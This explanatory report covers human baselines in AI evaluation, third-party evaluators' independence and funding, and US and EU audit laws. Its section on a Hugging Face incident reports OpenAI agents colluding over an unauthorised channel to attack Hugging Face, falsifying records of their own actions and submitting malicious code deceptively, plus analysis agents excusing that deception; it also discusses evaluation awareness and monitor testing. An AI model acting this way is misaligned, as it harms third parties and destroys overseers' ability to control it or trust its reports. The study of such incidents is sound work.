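Testing the model alone doesn't show how much it helps people either. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices computer-based biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, but the models often did better alone than the novices using them. The models' own scores would therefore have overstated what the novices could do with them. The gap between test scores and practical help was even wider in the laboratory.

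Human experts are also bad at predicting how novices will perform. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to forecast the trial's outcome before the results were known.

| | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists (median forecast) | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 8% | 16% |
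| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, and virologists both expected models to help novices much more than they did. Only 17 virologists took part, so the difference between the groups is uncertain. A model that imitated novices would also need to be checked against real results before anyone could trust it, because a more capable model could write a more convincing novice without being more accurate. After several trials, developers might be able to calibrate a simulation and use it to fill the gaps, although each new model would change the advice that novices receive.

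Trials are slow. METR (2026) reports that this one cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and that four people worked on it for more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it ran. Developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so METR proposes running large trials about every six months and using them to check the quicker tests done for each release. This only works if a developer can tighten its safeguards after a bad result, and a company can't take back a model's weights once it has published them.

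METR thinks money is a smaller obstacle than finding people to run the trials. Recruiting participants also takes work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats for which researchers invited more than 7,000 people. Over 2,000 registered, and staff checked every registration by hand and ended up with 527 usable teams. Trials with expert participants would be harder to run, and METR expects them to be necessary for some of the most serious risks.

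The laboratory result is also getting old. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, draw on about 60 years of collective laboratory experience to argue that biosecurity professionals rely too much on novices' lack of practical skill as a barrier. The wrong advice that Rodriguez and colleagues found gives this some support, because the models were part of what held the novices back in 2025. But the virologists also had laboratory experience, and they greatly overestimated the novices. Repeating the trial with current models would provide better evidence than either argument.

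### Measuring how long people take

METR's time horizon also depends on people, since it is measured by how long a human expert needs to complete a task. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, used more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours.

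Long tasks are more expensive to measure. In its January update, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks estimated to take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only five of the 31, compared with six of the earlier 14, and used estimates for the rest. The measured share fell from 43% to 16% just as new models made the long tasks more important.

If the time people need for a task is estimated rather than measured, any error in the estimate carries over to the model's time horizon. Suppose a model succeeds half the time on tasks that METR estimates take people 16 hours. If people could actually do them in eight, the model's time horizon would be eight hours. METR found that time horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023, so that error would equal more than four months of progress.

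The measured times are uncertain too. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* points out that people could drop tasks on which they were making no progress, and that METR mostly stopped them at eight hours. If three people finish a task in five, six and seven hours and seven others give up, the geometric mean is 5.9 hours, although most people would need longer. This matters because only 286 of the 558 attempts on the harder tasks in the original paper succeeded. METR instead expects the measured times to be too long, because the people it hires are unfamiliar with the tasks and an expert who knew the work would be faster.

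The motivation of the people used as the human baseline also matters. The discussion of the LessWrong post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* considers what would happen if better-motivated people did about twice as well on METR's longest tasks. On one measure that compares the model with people, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon would fall to 35.9 minutes, but the estimated date for reaching human level would move only from early to late 2026. The choice of human baseline therefore seems to affect the estimate for a particular model much more than the overall trend.

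Other tests define the human standard quite differently:

| Test | People | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' multiple-choice biology tests | Subject experts | 15 to 30 minutes per question |
| *ABC-Bench* (2026), on biology tasks done by AI agents | Biologists with a doctorate or similar experience | Up to five hours per task, for $200 |
| *TasteVal* (2026), on judgement in choosing experiments | 24 experienced researchers | 4 to 16 paid hours of reading beforehand |

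*TasteVal* has at least two experts attempt each task and uses the better result. A model could beat experts on a hurried quiz and lose to experts who had time to prepare, so a claim that it "beat human experts" means little without a description of the test conditions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers to state how many people took part, how they were qualified and recruited, and how their test differed from the model's. It asks developers who have no human comparison to explain why.

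It may also be getting harder to find people who will work without AI. In 2025, METR had software developers work on their own open-source projects and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. METR (2026) reports that more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% held back some tasks for the same reason. One completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Developers from an earlier study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, but neither result ruled out no effect. METR thinks the true benefit is probably larger, because the people and tasks that gain most from AI were the most likely to be missing. It had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

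People who agree to work without AI may use it anyway. In the laboratory trial, four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted occasionally using AI tools for study help. *ABC-Bench* monitored its biologists through screenshots and compared their answers with model-written ones. If such checks miss AI use, the human baseline partly reflects AI help, and the model under test looks less capable than it is.

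### What people do badly

Human evaluation takes a lot of time even when nobody has to run a trial. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes three experts who assessed whether AI systems had met the requirements of software tasks. They spent an estimated 58 hours on scoring and another 28.5 hours, a third of the total, on reaching agreement. The researchers had deliberately given them minimal instructions to capture the bias that ordinary human evaluation would show. A detailed rubric would probably have reduced the disagreement, but writing one also takes experts' time.

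The GRT 2 judges worked through a weekend without a break, and anyone reading reports for that long will probably get tired, start to skim and make more mistakes. Organisers could easily measure this by giving judges some of the same reports on the first and last days and comparing the verdicts. Models don't tire, but a model that gives the same verdict every time may be repeating the same mistake.

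Ahmad and colleagues warn that red-teaming can cause psychological harm, especially to members of marginalised groups, because it requires people to think like adversaries and read harmful material. They recommend mental-health support, fair pay and informed consent, and expect automation to reduce how much disturbing material people have to read. But commercial models are most likely to refuse to write attacks about subjects such as self-harm, so people may be left with the most upsetting work unless testers have a model that doesn't refuse.

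Outside experts also bring risks. Ahmad and colleagues point out that early access can give red-teamers an advantage in their own research or business, and that knowledge of a working attack can spread. Adding experts makes it more likely that someone will notice a fault, but it also increases the number of people who know how to exploit it.

Like the people who check Anthropic's audits, METR's reviewers read only part of the material. METR runs each model about 1,000 times in a time-horizon evaluation, and language models, keyword searches and staff pick out the runs that may involve cheating. Several people review each selected run, but they depend on the first filter to catch most of the cheating.

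The material is also becoming too difficult for people to judge. Ahmad and colleagues expect people to need more and more knowledge to judge how dangerous an answer is. Zhang and colleagues go further, writing that "even human experts can no longer reliably evaluate LLM performance". Their evidence is that novices with models beat experts on three of four biology tests, although those experts had at most half an hour per question and no model. An expert may also be able to recognise a bad answer without being able to produce a good one. Experts could check difficult answers more easily with a model, but their verdicts would then depend partly on the model's judgement.

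## Independent evaluators and who pays them

Third-party evaluators are organisations outside a developer that test its models or check its safety claims. They use models in this work, often the developer's own, so their reports can be independent in one sense but not in another. An evaluator is organisationally independent if the developer can't decide what it concludes or publishes, and statistically independent if its mistakes don't tend to fall on the same items as the developer's.

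Suppose a developer's model screens 10,000 transcripts, of which 100 contain harmful behaviour, and flags 80 of the 100. An outside evaluator then screens the same transcripts with the same model and its own rubric. It also flags 80 of the 100, but the developer had already flagged 78 of those, so the evaluator finds only two new cases. An equally accurate judge that made unrelated mistakes would flag 16 of the 20 that the developer missed. This judge and the evaluator's would look equally accurate on a labelled sample.

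The repeat screening still has some value, because the outsider could disclose the 80 cases if the developer had found them and kept quiet. By contrast, an employee of the developer who reads transcripts by hand would probably make different mistakes from the model, but the developer decides whether anyone hears about the findings.

### What the evaluators do and how they are funded

METR, the nonprofit behind the time-horizon estimates, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents. It is funded by donations, including from the UK AI Security Institute, and a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, but it accepts large amounts of free model use.

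Anthropic has given METR more access over time. For a 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR received internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR could also read five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, and it got answers to more than two dozen questions. In both cases METR was checking Anthropic's own argument, largely with evidence that Anthropic had supplied.

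Apollo Research looks for models that work against their developers' intentions and hide it. Tests on a finished model are a weak way to find such behaviour if the model recognises them, and Apollo found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort, according to the trade publication Forkast. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators should work inside the company during development, because a test just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, similarly said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that public release is no longer the important barrier for harm. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it supplies such evaluators. It also markets a monitoring tool, Watcher, a kind of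 commercial interest that METR doesn't have.

Transluce, a smaller research group, is now examining the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. The UK AI Security Institute is publicly funded, so no developer can threaten its budget, but it still depends on developers to voluntarily share unreleased models. It also relies heavily on AI models in its testing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the auditor in its first sabotage scenarios, and a language model does the first review of its cyber tests.

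Lack of money can push evaluators to rely on the developer's model. One evaluator told Axios that a responsible test of whether models can exploit unpublished software flaws would require buying information about such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. A leading AI company dismissed the problem, suggesting that its model could find new flaws on the open internet. That would save the evaluator the expense, but the model being tested would be supplying part of its own test.

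### What outsiders added to the Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face after finding an unauthorised way to communicate with one another during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed public account of an outside investigation into such an incident. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, carried out the investigation at OpenAI's offices.

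OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, why they did it, whether they hid it, how they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement left out whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, how it arose in training, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and repairs were adequate. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

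The plan allowed for two days on site. OpenAI first provided about 80 transcripts and then 200 more, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. It also provided a copy of the message board that the agents had used. To find out how much of the attack the transcripts covered, the investigators returned for a second visit, drew 100 messages from the board at random, and had an AI agent search the transcripts for each message's author. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the search found an author for only three of them. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 attack messages and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the activity.

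OpenAI then invited the team back and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the team already had. This time a simple text search had selected every agent that used the board. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators found who wrote 99. This implies, with 95% confidence, that missing agents wrote less than about 5% of the messages, assuming that the AI agent traced the messages correctly.

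Comparing two separately collected records was probably the outsiders' most valuable contribution. It doesn't require anyone to judge what is relevant, and it showed that the company's selection had missed most of the activity. The fuller data also changed the findings. The investigators learned only on their third visit that some agents had falsified parts of the records of their own actions, in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total.

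The investigators were much less independent of OpenAI in the statistical sense, because they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that also ran about 5% of the agents in the incident. They used agents since one person would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read all the transcripts, even at a conservative million tokens each.

METR describes several errors that followed. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. More worryingly, GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a bland, misleading description, and the analysis agent's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another analysis agent to review the case,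 it suggested that the first analysis agent might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

METR noticed no deliberate lying by the analysis agents but isn't confident that it would have. The count of 96 falsified transcripts is a minimum, because the GPT-5.6 Sol classifier that produced it missed some cases. The team read many messages and selected passages, along with some random ones, but the agents had produced more than a thousand pages of analysis and the investigators often had to defer to them. METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but says the work would have been impossible in six days without AI.

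Having an unrelated company's model read a random sample of the same transcripts would have given some idea of how many of these errors were specific to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI would have had to agree, and it may not want a competitor's model to process its unreleased model's reasoning. Free access to GPT-5.6 Sol, without its cyber filters and at very high speed, made it easier to use that model, though doing so was less independent.

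OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR was allowed to state whether the cuts mattered, and it says that OpenAI cut nothing important to METR's conclusions apart from what the report notes. METR also admits that it considered whether companies would invite outsiders in again when it made some decisions about drafting and redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes similar compromises. METR let the participating companies leave the exercise silently, and it sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR stands by its conclusions in both reports.

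The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists METR's requirements for a full investigation, which include running every model involved and searching the training data for similar incidents. At OpenAI, the investigators could do neither, although they did interview nine researchers. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, criticized OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation while setting very restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash.

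### Pledges, a letter and three dismissals

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. In the same month, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter about the terms. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all*, they want companies to choose evaluators that keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest, and to give several groups the same access as the company's own safety staff.

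About three weeks after Altman's pledge, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the incident. Korbak wrote, in posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), that OpenAI told him verbally he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but did not tell him what he had done wrong. He believes the real reason was his warnings that researchers are losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any intellectual property. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three urged the company to keep working with outside researchers.

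OpenAI disputes this account. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it says a thorough investigation found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It also says that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and that it agrees with the letter on preserving the ability to monitor models. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers. Neither side has published evidence that would settle the matter, and OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private.

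The dismissals affect evaluators whichever account is correct. METR relied partly on conversations with staff to learn how OpenAI had assembled its datasets. Employees who aren't sure what they may tell an outsider will probably say less, and evaluators can't request a dataset they haven't heard of. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports the researchers' warning that their former colleagues had already become more cautious.

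### What embedding has meant in practice

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access like that of its employees. Six METR staff received laptops, office space and internal tools. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions of material such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture.

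Other evaluators get less access than METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. METR was the only evaluator in the top tier when Anthropic announced the system.

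Three weeks later METR published its first assessment, on how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from this assessment, a broader right than the one it announced in October, possibly because the work had begun under earlier terms. METR could publish its main conclusions and a table listing the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

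Readers therefore know how much METR's conclusions depend on evidence they can't see, which is more than they usually learn from a developer's own report. But METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another analyst might have read it differently, but nobody outside the two organisations can examine it.

Secure access for a second evaluator would help with this. AVERI, an organisation that promotes AI auditing, proposes an enclave in which auditors can examine sensitive material without taking it away. MINT Lab quotes AVERI's Carly Tryens, who calls it a middle ground between "share everything" and "share nothing". A second team could use the enclave to examine the redacted evidence and report only whether it agreed with METR.

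OpenAI signed agreements on November 16 that give four evaluators separate tasks. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in the same week over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents.

| Evaluator | Task at OpenAI | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models subvert safeguards, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months, selected models and data |
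| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One run, with a second project not yet final |
| Transluce | Check the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, no publication about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Study models' internals during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

The terms give evaluators some protection. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. But it can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. A company that wanted to hide a problem could still delay disclosure for a long time by refusing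 to confirm what its staff had said.

Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post on the thezvi blog, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators can't read the company's internal chat, they can talk only to certain people, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The three former employees also see the agreements as a retreat. Goodfire is the least clearly independent of the four evaluators, since it will mainly help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire reportedly declined.

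OpenAI calls this a first phase and plans a longer Transluce project for early 2027. A fair test of the pledge would be whether that project gets the broader access OpenAI says it intends to give.

### The credit-rating argument

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl argues that a market for AI auditors would repeat what happened with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans into securities and paid the agencies to grade them. If an agency's analyst thought a bundle didn't deserve the top grade, the bank could take it to a more compliant agency. A strict agency would have lost business immediately, while the penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened an agency's survival.

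Scholl thinks the incentives could be worse in AI. Someone who buys a building wants strict fire codes because they could be hurt in a fire. A company that buys an AI system bears only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, so it may prefer a developer whose auditor is quick and undemanding.

The harm from shopping for a rating depends on how the evaluators' errors are related. Suppose three evaluators each have a 20% chance of passing an unsafe model, and their errors are independent. A developer with an unsafe model that can try them in turn and publish only a favourable report will get one 49% of the time. If all three have to publish, the model has only a 0.8% chance of passing all of them. But if the three use the same judge model and make the same mistakes, the chance is 20% either way. Having several evaluators is therefore a strong safeguard only if the developer can't suppress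 a report and the evaluators don't share their errors.

Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, shares Scholl's worry that evaluators who depend on developers for revenue will start "rubber-stamping stuff", as CNBC (2026) quotes him. He proposes that governments license independent verification organisations and set the safety outcomes they must test for. In the version Scholl describes, developers could volunteer in return for some protection from liability, and a verifier that failed to secure the required outcomes could lose its licence. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed a similar system in 2023, in which private regulators could also penalise a developer without dropping it as a client.

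That difference matters because a verifier that can only withhold certification loses revenue each time it is strict. But Scholl points out that the government had also certified the rating agencies. A licence helps only if the regulator can detect lax work early, and when failures are rare and catastrophic, there may be no clear sign of lax work until one happens.

Pooling the money is a more direct remedy. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants companies and governments to pay into a common fund, so that no evaluator's income depends on pleasing the company it examines. Anthropic also favours pooled or government money in the long term, but for now it is paying directly for evaluators from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, because it considers the work urgent. This is in some tension with Anthropic's own condition that evaluators should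 not depend financially on the company they evaluate, although a firm as large as Accenture can probably afford to lose one client.

A common fund wouldn't prevent shopping if developers could still choose who evaluates them. Random assignment would, but Scholl objects that it would remove the competition that is supposed to make evaluators improve their methods. Some competition could survive if a regulator tested evaluators on models with planted faults and gave more work to those that found the most.

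Developers also control access to their models. METR takes no payment from them but admits to softening its approach so that companies would keep taking part. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind two new laws on AI auditors, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they have to be careful "because we want them to let us back in". A pooled fund would not solve this problem unless the evaluators also had a right of access.

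### Whether evaluators mainly help developers

Some critics in the AI safety movement think that better funding wouldn't fix the basic problem. They argue that a test result can't protect anyone unless somebody has the power to stop a dangerous model, and that no outside evaluation has forced a company to hold one back. In their view, evaluators test companies' products at donors' or taxpayers' expense and give developers a reputation for openness. They also say that evaluators have reversed the burden of proof, because a company may proceed until an outsider shows that its model is dangerous, when the company should have to show that it is safe.

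The UK AI Security Institute broke GPT-5.6's safeguards in every round of testing, and OpenAI then repaired the weaknesses the institute had found. This gave the public a safer product and OpenAI expert testing, while OpenAI kept the decision on when to release.

METR replies that the world needs early, evidence-based warnings, which require both a view inside the companies and independent institutions able to analyse what they see. Evaluators have also tried to correct exaggerated ideas of their role. In an older statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR explained that it had only piloted informal evaluations and had no formal arrangements guaranteeing access. The need for this correction supports the critics' concern that people mistake evaluation for oversight.

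Defenders also argue that evaluators make regulation easier, because legislators can require companies to use existing organisations and methods. Illinois and California have begun to do so, which weakens the claim that evaluations merely distract from regulation. The argument about the burden of proof is harder to answer, because a test that finds no problems is usually weak evidence that a model has no rare failures.

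An evaluator could avoid depending on companies by testing only public models, without asking permission. It could then publish whatever it liked, but it could not see how companies train models or use them internally, and it might face legal trouble. Freedom to Tinker describes a 2024 workshop where speakers called for legal protection for such researchers.

Laws that require evaluation would give evaluators access, but perhaps not determine how much they learn. Bauer-Kahan believes that strong requirements can stop companies from testing only for show. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they need an assessment only to satisfy a rule, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. METR's investigation benefited from voluntary cooperation, because OpenAI brought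 the team back twice and provided the additional transcripts that exposed the falsified records.

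## Legal requirements for evaluation and the jobs they create

Evaluators who depend on a developer's goodwill can lose their access at any time. A law can make their position more secure, but most current rules either let developers test their own models or regulate evaluators without requiring anyone to hire one. The table lists the main rules in the European Union and the United States. Several apply only to "frontier" developers, which train the most advanced models.

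| Rule | Who must act | What they must examine | Must an outsider do it? | Could automated testing satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | The model, including by adversarial testing | No | Probably |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Companies that sign it | The same models and risks | Yes, with two exceptions | Only in part, because an outside evaluator has to take part |
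| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Their own compliance with the law | Yes, every year from 2028 | Only in part, because an outside auditor has to report |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Their own models' risks | No | Probably |
| California SB 813 | A state agency | The qualifications of evaluators | No | It requires no testing |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | A client's compliance with state law, if the client orders an audit | No, but auditors must register from 2029 | Only in part, because a registered auditor has to sign |
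| White House accord (voluntary) | The six companies that signed it | Their own controls and monitoring | Yes | Possibly, because it sets no method |

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. Developers must also conduct and document adversarial testing, or red-teaming, to find and reduce systemic risks. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

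The article doesn't specify who must do the testing, and the Act's preamble mentions both internal and independent external testing. A developer could therefore probably comply by having an attacker model test its new model and a judge model count the failures. A regulator would have some room to object under the words "state of the art". For example, if good practice includes checking a judge against human labels, a developer that skipped this step might fall short. But the developer's own staff could supply those labels, so the objection would create little work for outsiders.

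The EU's code of practice goes further. Companies may sign it to show that they comply with the Act, and signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models in addition to doing their own tests. They can skip the independent testing if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been independently tested, or if they looked for a qualified evaluator early on and couldn't find one. The second exception weakens the code's effect on jobs. Pay normally rises and newcomers train for the work when companies have to hire a scarce kind of worker, but here a shortage of evaluators can excuse a company from hiring any.

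The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself, and it may appoint independent experts, whom the developer doesn't choose, to do it. The Act doesn't require the Commission to appoint them.

### Illinois and New York

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the EU AI Act with the California and New York laws on frontier models, which generally have developers assess and disclose their own risks. Illinois's SB 315 adds independent verification. It passed the state House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and its audit requirement a year later.

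The audit mainly covers the company's conduct. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an annual check by an independent third party on whether the developer complies with the Act. The Act's main requirement is that developers write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must address topics including catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, third-party evaluations and the company's internal use of its models, according to the official summary reproduced in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

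If a developer promises in its framework to run an automated test of whether each new model can help with biological weapons, an auditor could confirm that the company ran the test and published the result without checking whether the test would have caught a dangerous model. The company would pass the audit because it kept its promise. A thorough auditor might also plant a fault to see whether the test detects it. The official summary doesn't mention this step, though it lists requirements for the auditor's access and for reporting, keeping and publishing the results. An auditor with a legal right to see the evidence is in a better position than most of today's evaluators, although the developer still chooses whom to hire.

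SB 315 also creates work that has little to do with testing. According to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), developers must regularly send the state's emergency management agency summaries of the risks from their internal use of frontier models. They must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. Both the companies and the state will need staff to handle these reports.

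New York's RAISE Act uses much the same template. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois closely followed the definitions and thresholds of the amended New York law and of California's 2025 law, SB 53. But Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) points out that neither the New York law nor the California law requires an outside audit. A developer that tests its models entirely with its own models could therefore probably comply in New York if it describes its practices honestly.

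### California's two laws on evaluators

California passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate the people who evaluate AI. One of them, SB 813, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors the agency recognises as experts in assessing AI risks (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The law expressly does not require developers to use one or undergo an audit, and the office of its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls it a voluntary framework.

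Applicants have to show the agency their qualifications and the benchmarks, technologies and methods they plan to use. The agency could use this step to limit careless automation by asking which model an applicant uses as a judge, how often that judge misses known failures, and whether it comes from the same family as the models it will grade. The law doesn't require the agency to ask these questions, but it does require the agency to consider whether an organisation employs or engages people with enough technical expertise, so an entirely automated evaluator would probably not qualify. The agency decides how many people are enough.

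A developer might still hire one of these organisations for legal protection. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit met a standard identified under SB 813 is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. This gives companies a reason to buy an audit, but little reason to buy a demanding one unless courts look closely at how the auditor worked.

An earlier version of the bill had two kinds of audit, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. One checked compliance with state law, and the other assessed a system against an "advanced safety standard". The enacted definition covers only controls necessary for compliance with state law. Lawmakers therefore dropped the second kind, which would have gone beyond the legal minimum.

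AB 1405 gives the agency until January 1, 2029 to set up a public registry of auditors, according to the official digest reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct covered audits. Auditors must give the client a report with a signed and dated statement that they followed the law. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry or refer the case to the attorney general.

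Earlier drafts of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The enacted version only bars them from seeking or accepting such a job while the audit is under way. This looser rule may make auditing more attractive to people who hope to work for a developer later, but it may also reduce their independence.

AB 1405 also exempts licensed accountants who meet certain conditions from some of its reporting and independence rules, because California's accountancy board already oversees them. Accounting firms know how to check whether a company follows its own procedures, which is most of what a compliance audit involves, so they could win a good part of this market without employing many red-teamers.

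The scheme itself needs staff. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports the agency's 2025 estimate that the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year under the version of the bill then before lawmakers.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company agrees to four layers of oversight: controls on its models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the board.

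The outside evaluator's task is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", in the wording quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An evaluator could satisfy this wording by planting misbehaviour and measuring how often the company's monitors catch it, which would be a valuable test, or by confirming that the monitors are switched on and that somebody receives the alerts. Software could do most of the work in either case.

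Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. The companies will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so auditors may apply standards that their clients wrote. The signatories acknowledge that it may make sense to turn these steps into law as the technology develops. Until then, the likely penalty for failing to appoint an auditor is embarrassment over breaking a public promise.

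### California's November proposals

California may soon go well beyond SB 813. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned a report from the Government Operations Agency, which worked with four outside experts, and presented it in Washington on November 18. According to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the report recommends that the state set baseline standards for AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Newsom had also ordered state agencies to put SB 813 and AB 1405 into effect faster than the laws require.

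UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that, under the proposal, licensed verification organisations would turn the state's standards into test procedures, assess models continually and give regulators unredacted findings. Software could run these procedures, but a licensed organisation would have to design them and answer for the results. Unredacted findings would also help with a problem METR encountered at Anthropic, where the public version of its assessment left out most of its best evidence. Regulators who could read everything would be better able to tell a careful audit from a superficial one.

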